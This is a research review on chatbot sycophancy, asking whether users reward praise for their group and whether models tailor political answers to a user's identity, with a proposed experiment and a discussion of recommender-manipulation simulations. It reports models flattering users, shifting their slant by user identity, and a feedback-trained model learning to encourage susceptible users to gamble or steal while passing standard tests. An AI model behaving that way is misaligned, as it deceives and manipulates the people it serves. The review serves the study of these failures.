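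The experiments also had no neutral replies for comparison, so we can't tell whether participants enjoyed the endorsement or just disliked being told off. If they mostly disliked being told off, a chatbot could earn nearly as much approval by declining to judge, with little need for praise. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took a reply with no verdict as quiet approval. Endorsement and disapproval also differ more sharply than most pairs of replies in training data, which may be why Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest preference for agreeable replies there.

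Some of the results fit the Bayesian account. Participants often described the endorsing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the second experiment endorsement had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Someone who believes she was in the right may rate an endorsement highly because she thinks it is accurate.

*Personal Validation Effect in LLMs* (Pataranutaporn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied flattery that doesn't judge anything the user did. Earlier research had found that people rate positive predictions about themselves more favourably than negative ones, whatever the source. The study extended this to language models using fictitious predictions, and participants considered the positive ones more valid, reliable, personalised and useful. A flattering prediction doesn't endorse an opinion or mention a group, so this is fairly direct evidence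 for personal validation. But most people think reasonably well of themselves, so a flattering prediction also agrees with something they already believe.

### Political opinions, with and without facts

Quarrels with friends are a long way from nuclear waste. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested validation on political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people. (Van Bavel, whose model of party loyalty gives weight to belonging, is one of the researchers.)

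*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their opinion, another with a version instructed to question it, and a third with a version given no special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation. The second experiment had 1,019 participants and used GPT-5 to discuss abortion, immigration and universal health care.

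Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme (by 2.68 percentage points) and more certain (by 4.04), while the questioning chatbots made them less extreme (by 2.28) and less certain. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one.

These changes are small, as expected from a brief chat about a subject on which most Americans made up their minds long ago. The differences in how people saw the chatbots seem to have been larger. Participants considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased, and when they could choose, they consistently chose the validating ones.

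Validation also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which supports the personal-validation view. People seem to take agreement with their politics as a compliment to themselves, and the campaigner might take praise for environmentalists in the same way. Her high rating would then come from vanity, even though it looked like group loyalty.

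The third experiment is the most useful here because it separated facts from validation. Rathje and colleagues assigned 1,183 people to GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Some of the validating chatbots gave facts supporting the participant's opinion, and others validated it without facts. The researchers divided the questioning chatbots the same way.

People who talked to a validating chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a questioning one, but only when the chatbots provided facts. One-sided facts therefore changed what people believed, but how much they enjoyed the conversation depended mainly on validation. Batista and Griffiths found something similar with the number puzzle, where the choice of examples seemed to matter more than an enthusiastic tone.

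A list of leaks at storage sites would then make the campaigner surer that waste is dangerous, while "your concerns make complete sense" would make the conversation pleasant. If she rates conversations by how much she enjoys them, a policy could get high ratings without giving her any facts, and her 20% would stay about where it was.

The results on quarrels, where endorsement changed people's beliefs a great deal, probably differ from this one because someone who asks about a quarrel wants an outsider's verdict and hasn't heard one yet. The campaigner has heard hundreds of opinions about nuclear waste, so she learns very little from another one.

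The third experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of validation without facts. It probably had about 240 people in each condition, and the effects on extremity in the first experiment were only two or three points. Enjoyment is also an imperfect guide to ratings, because a user may enjoy a conversation and still rate it poorly if she learned nothing from it. The study was still a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when Hedrih described it in January 2026.

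### Validating an opinion and praising a group

A chatbot can validate someone's opinion on a group-tied topic without praising the group. If told to validate a gun owner's opinion, it could agree with him about bans, compliment his thinking or praise responsible gun owners, and any of these replies would follow the instructions. So although all four topics in these experiments divide Americans along group lines, people were not necessarily rewarding chatbots for taking their group's side.

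The enjoyment that Rathje and colleagues attribute to validation could have come from agreement, personal praise or siding with the user's group. Researchers could learn more with little extra work by marking which replies in the transcripts praised a group and checking whether people enjoyed those conversations more. Even if they did, the praise might not be the cause, because a chatbot is more likely to praise gun owners after a user mentions that he is one, and people who mention it may already care more about the subject.

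It would be useful to compare these results with validation on a topic unrelated to group identity. If personal validation explains the whole effect, people should enjoy having their opinion of cats validated about as much as an equally strong opinion on gun control. If group loyalty matters, they should enjoy validation more on gun control. The control group's conversation about pets doesn't provide this comparison, because those chatbots weren't instructed to take the participant's side.

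A chatbot can present opposing views and still earn users' trust. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026) describes research on news chatbots that give balanced accounts. People with different ideologies trusted these chatbots, and people with strong conspiracy beliefs tended to respond well to them.

This result can be reconciled with the others because a balanced chatbot includes the reader's own side, whereas the questioning chatbots were instructed to challenge it. The campaigner may be content with a reply that explains what worries environmentalists and then why the geologists disagree. She could see the first half as fair treatment of her group, or just as evidence that the chatbot is well informed. She might also trust a balanced chatbot but still choose a flattering one if both were available.

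### Flattery over weeks and months

A single conversation can't show whether people get tired of compliments. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) collected 12,766 conversations between AI systems and 3,075 people across five preregistered studies, and followed some users for three weeks. They report that sycophantic AI immediately gives users emotional support and raises their self-esteem, but that over time dealing with other people comes to feel harder and less satisfying.

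This is another case in which personal validation changes users without appealing to group identity. Such validation may also weaken the influence of groups. If the campaigner gets some of her self-esteem from a chatbot and sees less of her friends, their disapproval may matter less to her, and she would have less reason to defend their beliefs. This is a guess that needs evidence before anyone relies on it, but it shows that the personal and group accounts can lead to opposite predictions about how users change over time.

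*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers much longer conversations, with 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had some marker of sycophancy, and 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship between user and chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on how such delusions develop, reports that messages ascribing grand significance were also associated with continued conversation.

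Continued use is a sign of approval, so these logs give some support to the personal-validation view. The praise in them was also almost the opposite of identity affirmation, because a chatbot that tells a user he has made a historic discovery implies that he stands apart from everyone else.

But we can't tell from the logs whether praise kept people talking. Someone who is delusional may both invite extravagant praise and be unable to stop talking, and the study had no comparison group of unharmed users. An AI model classified most of the messages, although its labels matched the researchers' nearly as well as the researchers' labels matched one another's. The study also covered only nineteen people, all harmed by chatbots, so we can't infer much from it about how the average user rates a reply about nuclear waste.

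### A proposed experiment

To measure g, researchers need to vary praise for a group while keeping agreement and personal praise fixed. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues didn't do this. In *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played users with clear political identities, so the study tests how chatbots behave, not what people reward.

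In this proposed experiment, researchers would recruit environmental campaigners and residents of oil towns and ask them, a week before the chatbot session, how likely it is that engineers can store nuclear waste safely. The delay makes people less likely to stick to their first answer just to appear consistent. Each participant would then tell a chatbot which group they belong to, ask it about waste storage and read a reply with two parts.

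The first part gives an estimate and a reason for it. For half the participants the estimate matches their own, and for the other half it is 40 points away. Researchers should choose a question on which credible estimates differ widely, so that both versions can cite a real one. (Waste storage may turn out to be a poor choice for this reason.)

The second part is a single sentence, either "You have clearly thought hard about this," "Environmentalists have clearly thought hard about this," or the neutral "Many people have clearly thought hard about this." Only the subject changes, so the compliments are about equally strong. To check that the effect depends on the reader's group, oil-town residents would read the same three sentences, and a fourth version would praise oil towns.

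Afterwards, participants would rate the reply, say how often they think the chatbot is right, and again estimate the chance of safe storage. Researchers would analyse the ratings and the estimates separately.

If the personal-validation view is right, praise for "you" should raise the campaigners' ratings, and praise for "environmentalists" should raise them only to the extent that the campaigners take it as a compliment to themselves. To test this, some replies could contain one compliment of each kind and others two personal compliments. If group praise works only by flattering the individual, the two combinations should earn about the same ratings. If the campaigners prefer the combination that includes their group, they are getting something from group praise that personal praise doesn't provide.

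If the agreement view is right, the matching estimate should account for most of the approval, and praise for environmentalists should add little, since the chatbot has already given its position on waste.

Praise might also raise approval only when the chatbot disagrees with the user. This result would support the view that affirmation makes people more receptive, but only if praised participants also moved further towards the chatbot's estimate than unpraised participants did.

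The results from Cheng and colleagues' third experiment imply that quality ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If group praise adds 0.23 points more than personal praise (half the effect of endorsement in that experiment), researchers would need about 590 campaigners per sentence to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three main sentences would require nearly 1,800. Testing whether praise works differently when the chatbot disagrees would take about four times as many, or roughly 7,000, if that difference were also 0.23 points. Running the experiment would be affordable, but recruiting that many environmental campaigners would be difficult, so a broader group, such as supporters of a political party, may be better.

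Some participants should also choose between two replies shown side by side, because developers collect much of their training data that way. This could change the results. Someone who reads "Environmentalists have clearly thought hard about this" on its own may simply be pleased. If she sees it next to the same reply with "you" in place of "Environmentalists", she will probably notice the flattery, and may then pick whichever reply flatters her less.

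## Do AI systems adapt to a user's group as well as to stated opinions?

Even if the campaigner would reward praise for environmentalists, a chatbot can't take advantage of that unless it treats environmentalists differently from other users. Researchers can test for this without collecting ratings by asking a model the same question several times, changing only what they tell it about the user, and comparing the answers.

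Perez and colleagues (2022) tested whether models adapt their answers to the user. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023), which reused their tests, describes one that combined 17 topics from a political quiz with 58 invented identities. The models tended to give the answer that the invented user would prefer. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, offered part of an explanation. They analysed people's choices between replies, using the same Anthropic collection that Bhattacharjee and colleagues later graded. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, though truthfulness helped too. But the prompts in the 2022 tests described both the user's identity and opinions, so we can't tell from the results whether a model responds to the group or only to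 the opinion.

### An identity with no opinion attached

Fu and colleagues studied the effects of a user's group and stated opinions separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026). They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 450 dilemmas about government policy, covering the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and had Americans check them. They then gave each dilemma a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, after stricter air-quality standards came in, investment in new renewable energy projects rose by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 12%.

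Thirteen language models commented on these news items, in up to 200 words, under four conditions. In the baseline condition, a model received only the news item. In the second, it also received an identity cue, which named one of the Pew Research Center's nine political types for Americans (such as "Committed Conservatives") and included a short profile of the group. In the third, it received a stated opinion instead of the identity cue. This was a first-person passage that argued for the left or the right without indicating the writer's group. In the fourth, it received both.

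Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the researchers measured how far the average score moved from the baseline. The identity cue alone moved all 13 models significantly towards the position they would predict for someone in that group. The two most changeable models, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7, moved up to 9 points right for right-leaning users and up to 7 points left for left-leaning ones.

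To compare models, Fu and colleagues added each model's rightward movement for one side to its leftward movement for the other. A model that moves 5 points right for conservatives and 3 points left for progressives has a susceptibility of 8. Kimi-K2.5 had a susceptibility of 15.8 to identity and −5.2 to opinion, meaning that it moved away from users' stated opinions. Llama-3.3-70B responded more to opinion (10.3) than to identity (4.6). Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two susceptibilities was −0.76, so the models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinions.

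A developer who tested Kimi-K2.5 only with stated opinions would conclude that it resists adapting to its users, and would miss how much it adapts when a user mentions a group. The exact ranking is less reliable because it covers only thirteen models.

The models received the user's identity in their background instructions and the opinion in the user's message, and this difference in placement might have affected the comparison. The researchers therefore swapped the positions for two of the models. Identity and opinion both still had significant effects, so placement alone doesn't explain them.

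When a model received both cues, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The average movement was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas the separate effects summed to between 6.6 and 10.5. The combined effect was usually close to the larger of the two separate effects.

Identity sometimes outweighed a user's stated opinion when the two conflicted. When a Committed Conservative argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8. The GPT-OSS-120B result is better evidence, because left-leaning opinions pushed Kimi-K2.5 to the right even without an identity cue. The judges agreed less in this condition, so the sizes of these shifts are uncertain.

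Training on the user's ratings would presumably discourage that behaviour, since she would find it irritating. An identity cue helps a policy win approval most when the user hasn't said what she thinks.

### Why the slant is harder to notice

The judges also marked comments that treated one side as the only defensible one (structural bias) and comments that left out one side's facts (selection bias).

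| What the model received | Structural bias | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| News item only | 18% | 9% |
| Identity cue | 30% | 20% |
| Stated opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

A comment written for a particular group leaned towards that group but was more likely to look balanced than one written in response to an opinion. The user also has less reason to suspect it. If the campaigner argues against a power station and the chatbot agrees, she may wonder whether it is humouring her. If she only mentions her job and gets a measured comment that leans her way, she probably wouldn't notice the slant unless she read the oil-town resident's version. Part of the difference in the table may arise because comments that moved further also tended to have more of these faults.

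Fu and colleagues measured whether a model takes the position it expects the group to hold. This is closer to agreeing with a belief the user hasn't stated than to affirming the user's identity. The prompt barred the models from mentioning the user's persona or social category, so they couldn't openly praise the group. The prompt also specified that the analysis was for a user with the given background, and a model could reasonably interpret that as a request to write for that kind of reader.

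The study has other limits. An AI model wrote the material, AI models judged the comments, and two of the three judges were also among the 13 models being tested. People also scored 100 of the comments, and the correlation between their scores and the AI scores was 0.63. The groups come from a 2021 classification of Americans, and each test was a single exchange. No users rated the comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the adaptation would have earned their approval.

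*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a test in which two models explained ten American political topics to real people, with access to each participant's earlier conversations. Participants rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views, so the test did not need AI judges. These ratings do not show whether participants approved of the explanations, since someone can recognise their own opinions in an explanation and still disapprove of it.

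### Ideology in a user's biography

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question by testing ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They call what they found ideological mimicry. In one part of the study, they gave a model a short biography of the user, then asked it to answer a question from a national election survey on a five-point scale. The 2,700 biographies varied the user's political ideology, race, gender, age and education.

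Models moved towards liberal positions when the biography called the user liberal, and towards conservative positions when it called the user conservative. Among open-weight models, the gap between the two ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points. Ideology accounted for 12% to 37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, while no other trait accounted for more than 2%.

This result doesn't depend on AI judges because the models chose from fixed answers. It supports the finding that models adapt to a label, and it suggests which labels matter. The groups in the study by Fu and colleagues are political by definition, and their profiles describe the members' politics. A user's race or age alone provides much less information about their politics, and models apparently don't infer much from it. The campaigner's job reveals her politics, so she probably resembles the users with political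 labels. The oil-town resident is harder to place because neither study tested groups based on a town or an industry. A chatbot might treat his home as a political signal or as an ordinary fact about him.

The label "liberal" also makes for an awkward test of group identity, because it both names a group and sums up a set of opinions. A user who calls herself liberal has nearly told the model what she thinks about gun control. A cleaner test would use a group whose typical view on the question is known but doesn't define the group.

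The study includes two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, whose system card dates from October 2026. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives was 0.68 points for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5, smaller than for any of the open models but still clear. Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9% of the biography questions, but the effect remained when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared only questions that models had answered for users of different ideologies. They left Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of this part because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts, and it failed to answer more often when the user was conservative than when the user was liberal.

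Users can also reveal their politics through vocabulary. The researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while the other two each switched in at most 0.9%. Contested terms can carry assumptions, so a model that changes its answer may be responding to those assumptions as well as to the kind of person who uses the term.

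### Does approval training teach this?

Approval training can produce group-specific replies only if the policy can tell the groups apart. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are campaigners, who score replies that praise environmentalists one point higher than other replies, and half are oil-town residents, who score them one point lower. If the policy can't tell who is asking, replies with praise score no better on average than other replies, and their share stays at its starting level of, say, 30%. If it can tell, the ideal-case rule with β at 2 raises that share to about 76% for campaigners and cuts it to about 5% for residents.

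Ratings from users are riskier than ratings from paid workers because they can teach a model what works on particular kinds of people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid worker who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what works on average. But it may know a good deal about a user, especially if the chatbot keeps notes on past conversations.

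The best-known failure of approval training involved flattery of users in general. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering and agreeable. According to *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026), OpenAI's statement showed that human raters had rewarded cheerful, supportive and non-confrontational answers, and that the reward model had learned to score such answers higher. That explains why a chatbot would be too nice to everyone, but it isn't evidence that the update treated environmentalists and oil-town residents differently.

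Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to treat users differently based on their character. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as gambling, drink or theft. Some users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged giving in, and the others to replies that discouraged it. The chatbot had notes on each user's character, which described the first group as easily led. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them to give in and to give everyone else proper advice.

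The model also learned the harmful behaviour from less revealing notes. In a follow-up, half of the users rewarded encouragement, and the only difference in the notes was that those users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned faster from these notes than from descriptions of gullible users, perhaps because a warning that someone is gullible makes a model more careful. If a favourite colour can serve as a cue, so can membership of an environmental group, provided that members rate replies differently from other users.

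Standard tests of sycophancy mostly failed to detect the change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. A model that flattered one group and treated everyone else normally could probably pass the same tests.

Another of their settings, called political-questions, is closer to the campaigner's case. The researchers generated 3,200 opening messages for each of four kinds of simulated user (liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right). In one message, a user worries that schools are neglecting handwriting and mental arithmetic in favour of screens, and asks what the chatbot thinks. The chatbot is told only to be a helpful assistant. It isn't told the user's ideology, so it has to infer the user's views from the message.

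After the chatbot gives a single reply, a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct predicts the user's rating from 1 to 10. The researchers tell this rating model the user's ideology and that the user "will prefer responses which align with their ideology". They average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. They treat the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs down. They then train the chatbot on both groups and repeat the process with the new version.

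The model was sycophantic at the start and became more so, until it strongly agreed with even the most extreme users. But the researchers had instructed the raters to prefer ideological agreement. The experiment therefore shows that training teaches a model to satisfy such a preference, but it doesn't show whether people have it. The instructions also didn't specify whether "align" meant agreeing with the user's claim or praising the user's side, so a reply could get a high rating by doing either.

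Williams and colleagues also tried using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the political setting, they expected it to reject at most a quarter of the conversations, because only one of the four ideologies produced especially problematic replies. A harm filter would presumably let through a reply telling the campaigner that environmentalists have been right all along.

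In a more recent experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on scores from an AI judge rather than from a simulated user. They picked 20 values that sound desirable, such as empathy and social harmony, and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write scoring rules for each. Although nobody had mentioned sycophancy, the rules for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with rules that favoured each value and, separately, with rules that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained to favour the values agreed with users inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favour the opposites. For every value, the rate was higher when the rules favoured it than when they favoured its opposite.

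Three points is a small effect, and the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random gave mixed results. The scoring rules also didn't depend on the user's group. But a company could easily write a rule that rewards respect for users' identities, and it would be worth testing whether a judge would then give extra points for praising environmentalists to an environmentalist.

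The choice of human raters also matters. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while raters in Community Alignment chose it 2.3 points less often. So training on Chatbot Arena votes could reward agreement in cases where training on Community Alignment would slightly discourage it.

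None of these experiments trained a model on real people's ratings while varying what it knew about their groups. Current models could also have learned to adapt before anyone rated their replies. Newspapers for conservatives differ from newspapers for liberals, so a model could learn to match an article to its readers by predicting text. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say their study can't identify the cause, and suggest comparing versions of the same model from successive stages of training. If the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives widened after approval training, that would be fairly good evidence that approval had contributed.

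### Complacency and legitimate tailoring

Germani and Spitale object to calling any of this behaviour "sycophancy", because a language model has no interests to advance. They prefer "complacency", by which they mean a tendency to go along with the user's input because the training data, reward signals and design favour agreement over correction. They worry that "sycophancy" draws attention away from the developers, who choose what to reward.

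Germani and Spitale are right about where to look for the cause, and the definition of sycophancy used here doesn't include a motive. But complacency describes how models respond to opinions better than how they respond to groups. A complacent model leaves the user's claims unchallenged. In the identity-only condition, the user made no claims, and the models inferred a position from the user's identity and moved towards it. Their suggested measures include how often a model accepts false premises and how often it offers corrections unasked. A reply that praises environmentalists and omits waste could do well on the first measure, and a neutral question gives the model nothing to correct.

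A more serious objection is that adapting to a group can be good service. If the oil-town resident asks about a new emissions rule, he probably wants to know what will happen to jobs at the refinery, so a reply that starts there is more useful to him than one that starts with polar ice. Policy questions also depend on values, so a model that leans right for a conservative hasn't necessarily said anything false. Fu and colleagues accept that predicting a group's position can be statistically valid, but they object that it treats a person as an average member of the group.

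One useful test is whether the user wanted the adaptation. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that users should choose a role for the chatbot, such as a concierge who carries out requests or a coach who challenges them. The chatbot would give reasons when it disagrees, and the user could overrule it. If the campaigner asks for the best case against a storage site, she has requested a one-sided answer, but asking whether storage is safe is not a request for the answer that campaigners like.

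Tailoring is hardest to defend when the user's claim is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages containing claims they had already classified, and counted how often each model agreed with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone other than the user had little effect on the rate.

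That is good evidence that knowing about a user can make a model less willing to correct her. The evidence isn't specific to groups, because each profile describes a whole invented person and the researchers designed each message to draw agreement from that person.

### Keeping the cue from the model

Telling a model to disregard what it knows about someone works badly. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models to make decisions about other people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured each answer by the log odds of "yes" against "no". Including race and gender changed GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 on average. The difference grew to 4.64 when the model was told to ignore this information, and to 9.24 when it was asked what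 it would have decided without knowing it. The instructions reduced some of the systematic favouritism but moved individual answers further from those the model gave without the information.

Hiding the information is more reliable. Christian and Mazor let the models rewrite a question and send only the new version to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 30%, and Qwen's rewritten questions often still contained "he" or "she". When the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, the models mostly accepted it.

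They report that the same method greatly reduced sycophancy towards users who had stated a position. In a minority of cases, a model still agreed with the user after receiving the blind answer. They didn't test hiding the user's own group, because the race and gender in their experiment were those of the person being judged. The method should also work for cues about the user's group, because a copy can't adapt to information it never receives.

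Hiding the cue completely may be difficult. A program can delete "I'm an environmental campaigner" from a message but leave "toxic dump" where another user would have written "storage site", and the experiments on contested terms suggest that such wording can change the answer. Rewriting the whole question in neutral language would remove more of the cue but might change what the campaigner asked. Hiding the resident's background would also prevent the chatbot from talking about his refinery.

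Other remedies have had less success. Fu and colleagues gave five models political personas, including a centrist one, to test whether this would make them harder for users to sway. The persona changed a model's starting position but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users could move it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the increase in inappropriate agreement fell from 7 points to 2.4 when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message. Adding such a conversation is hardly practical, but the result suggests that where a company inserts its notes on a user matters. The same researchers propose leaving profiles out when a question calls for factual correction.

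A developer could also use a blinded copy to measure whether the answer changes with the user. The developer would remove the cues from the campaigner's question about waste storage, send it to the blinded copy, and compare the two replies. If the blinded copy puts the chance of safe storage at 60% and the campaigner is told 40%, something about her or her wording has changed the answer. If both replies give 60% and hers also compliments environmentalists, the estimate hasn't changed, and the developer would need her ratings to find out how the compliment affected them.

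## What simulated users with changing preferences or beliefs leave out

Comparing a chatbot's replies to different users can show that it compliments environmentalists, but not how much approval the compliments win. To find out before release, without experimenting on the public, a developer will probably use simulated users. Researchers designed most existing simulated users to expose a different kind of manipulation, in which a system gains engagement by changing what people like or believe. A system might also gain engagement by praising people for who they already are, without changing them, and these simulations mostly can't show that.

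### A recommender that changes what people like

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users of a recommender system, a program that decides which posts or videos a person sees next. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a recommender can raise engagement by shifting users towards the easier ones.

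In the simulation, a user's preference u and an item x are both arrows of length one in a plane. Engagement is their dot product u·x, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. If a user's preference points to 130°, engagement is 1 for an item at 130°, 0 for an item at 220° and about −0.77 for an item at 270°.

At each step the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one. Her chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the mix times e^(c u·x), where c measures how consistently she picks what she likes. If half the items match her preference exactly and half are at right angles to it, she picks a matching item 73% of the time when c is 1 and 98% of the time when c is 4. Carroll and colleagues set c at 1 for users at 80° and at 4 for users at 270°, so users at 270° are more predictable and a recommender can get more engagement from them.

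The user's preferences also drift towards what she expects to see, so someone whose feed is full of cooking videos will gradually come to like cooking. After seeing one mix of items, she expects the next to contain even more of the most common kind (after a mix of 60% one kind and 40% another, she expects about 77% of the first). Her preferences then shift towards ones that would make her enjoy the mix she expects, though she gives nine-tenths of the weight to her current preferences.

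To judge whether a change is worrying, Carroll and colleagues compare it with "safe shifts", meaning changes that they have some reason to trust. They take the items a user picked and work out how engaging the same items would have been under the safe preferences. The distance is the difference, added up over time:

D = Σ (u_actual · x − u_safe · x)

One version of the safe preferences is the user's initial preferences. Another is the preferences she would have developed through "natural" drift, with a recommender that picks at random.

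Some recommenders were trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at the total reward over a whole interaction. Others were myopic and optimised only for the next step. The penalised versions also had to score well under both kinds of safe preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
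| Reinforcement learning, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The simulated users' preferences started at around 130°. With a random recommender, most drifted towards 80°, but unpenalised reinforcement learning moved them to the other attractive point, at 270°. Engagement was high, but the items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and produced a feed that users would have liked from the start.

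With this method, developers don't have to know in advance how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 short records of what simulated users had seen and picked, and it learned the drift well enough to stand in for the users during training. But they had to assume the choice rule, which turns a user's state into feedback. They expect specifying this rule to be difficult for real users, whose preferences also depend on what they believe about the world. A taste for hearing one's group praised would belong in the choice rule, so the simulation will leave it out unless developers add it.

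### Simulated political opinions

Simulations of political opinion come closer to the campaigner's case, but they also leave out her group. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), a recommender learned to polarise simulated users with its early suggestions, because later suggestions that suited their new opinions then succeeded more reliably.

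The same paper describes two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, so it can't predict that only Alice is likely to want an article about federal politics. Bob's motive is social, similar to the campaigner's. But the model represents whatever drives a user's clicks with a single hidden variable, and according to a footnote, the paper uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This simplification is sensible for studying polarisation, but it merges what the campaigner thinks about waste with how much she enjoys hearing her side praised.

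*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis, gives each simulated user a political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right). The program draws this belief from one of two distributions, modelled on Democrats and Republicans, after which the user's party "has no further bearing" on the simulation. Users are more likely to click on articles whose slant is close to their belief. Articles also pull a user's belief towards their slant, unless the two are more than one point apart, in which case they push it away.

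Sparr rewarded one recommender only for clicks on far-left and far-right articles. It learned to show users moderate articles first and extreme ones later, and most users ended up at one of the two extremes. Users clicked on 59% of its suggestions, compared with 60% for a recommender rewarded for any click, so click rates alone would hardly have revealed the difference.

To include an article that praises environmentalists, Sparr would have to give it a slant, say −0.6. The campaigner would then click on it because −0.6 is close to her own belief. The simulation cannot represent praise for her group separately from agreement with her.

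These simulations are typical. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reviews mathematical models of how AI systems and users affect each other. Its models of people who view recommended content mostly track preferences or opinions, though some include boredom or loyalty to the platform. In the general scheme the paper uses to compare the models, users are affected only by the AI system's output and random disturbances, so a simulated campaigner is not directly influenced by fellow campaigners.

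### Why the distance stays at zero

A preference simulator could be designed to represent affirmation. If each reply is a vector x of three numbers, for usefulness, agreement and group affirmation, and the campaigner's preference u is (1, 1, g), then u·x is the approval formula for identity affirmation, with g as the weight on praise for her group. A policy trained on this simulated user could learn to praise environmentalists.

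The safe-shift distance would still miss it. If praise doesn't change the campaigner's preferences, u_actual and u_safe are the same, and every term in the sum is zero however much praise she receives. The penalty may even backfire. It adds a second score to the training objective, the engagement that a reply would earn under her initial preferences. When her preferences haven't changed, this score counts her approval again, so training pushes harder towards whatever she already rewards.

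The natural-drift version may give a distance above zero. Suppose the campaigner would have lost some of her taste for praise if the chatbot had picked its replies at random, so that g would have fallen from 1 to 0.5. A reply with a group affirmation of 0.8 then adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the distance. This version treats keeping someone as she was as a form of influence, which seems right. But if her taste for praise would have lasted anyway, this distance is zero as well. It is also unclear what a random chatbot would be like, since nobody would use one that picked its sentences at random.

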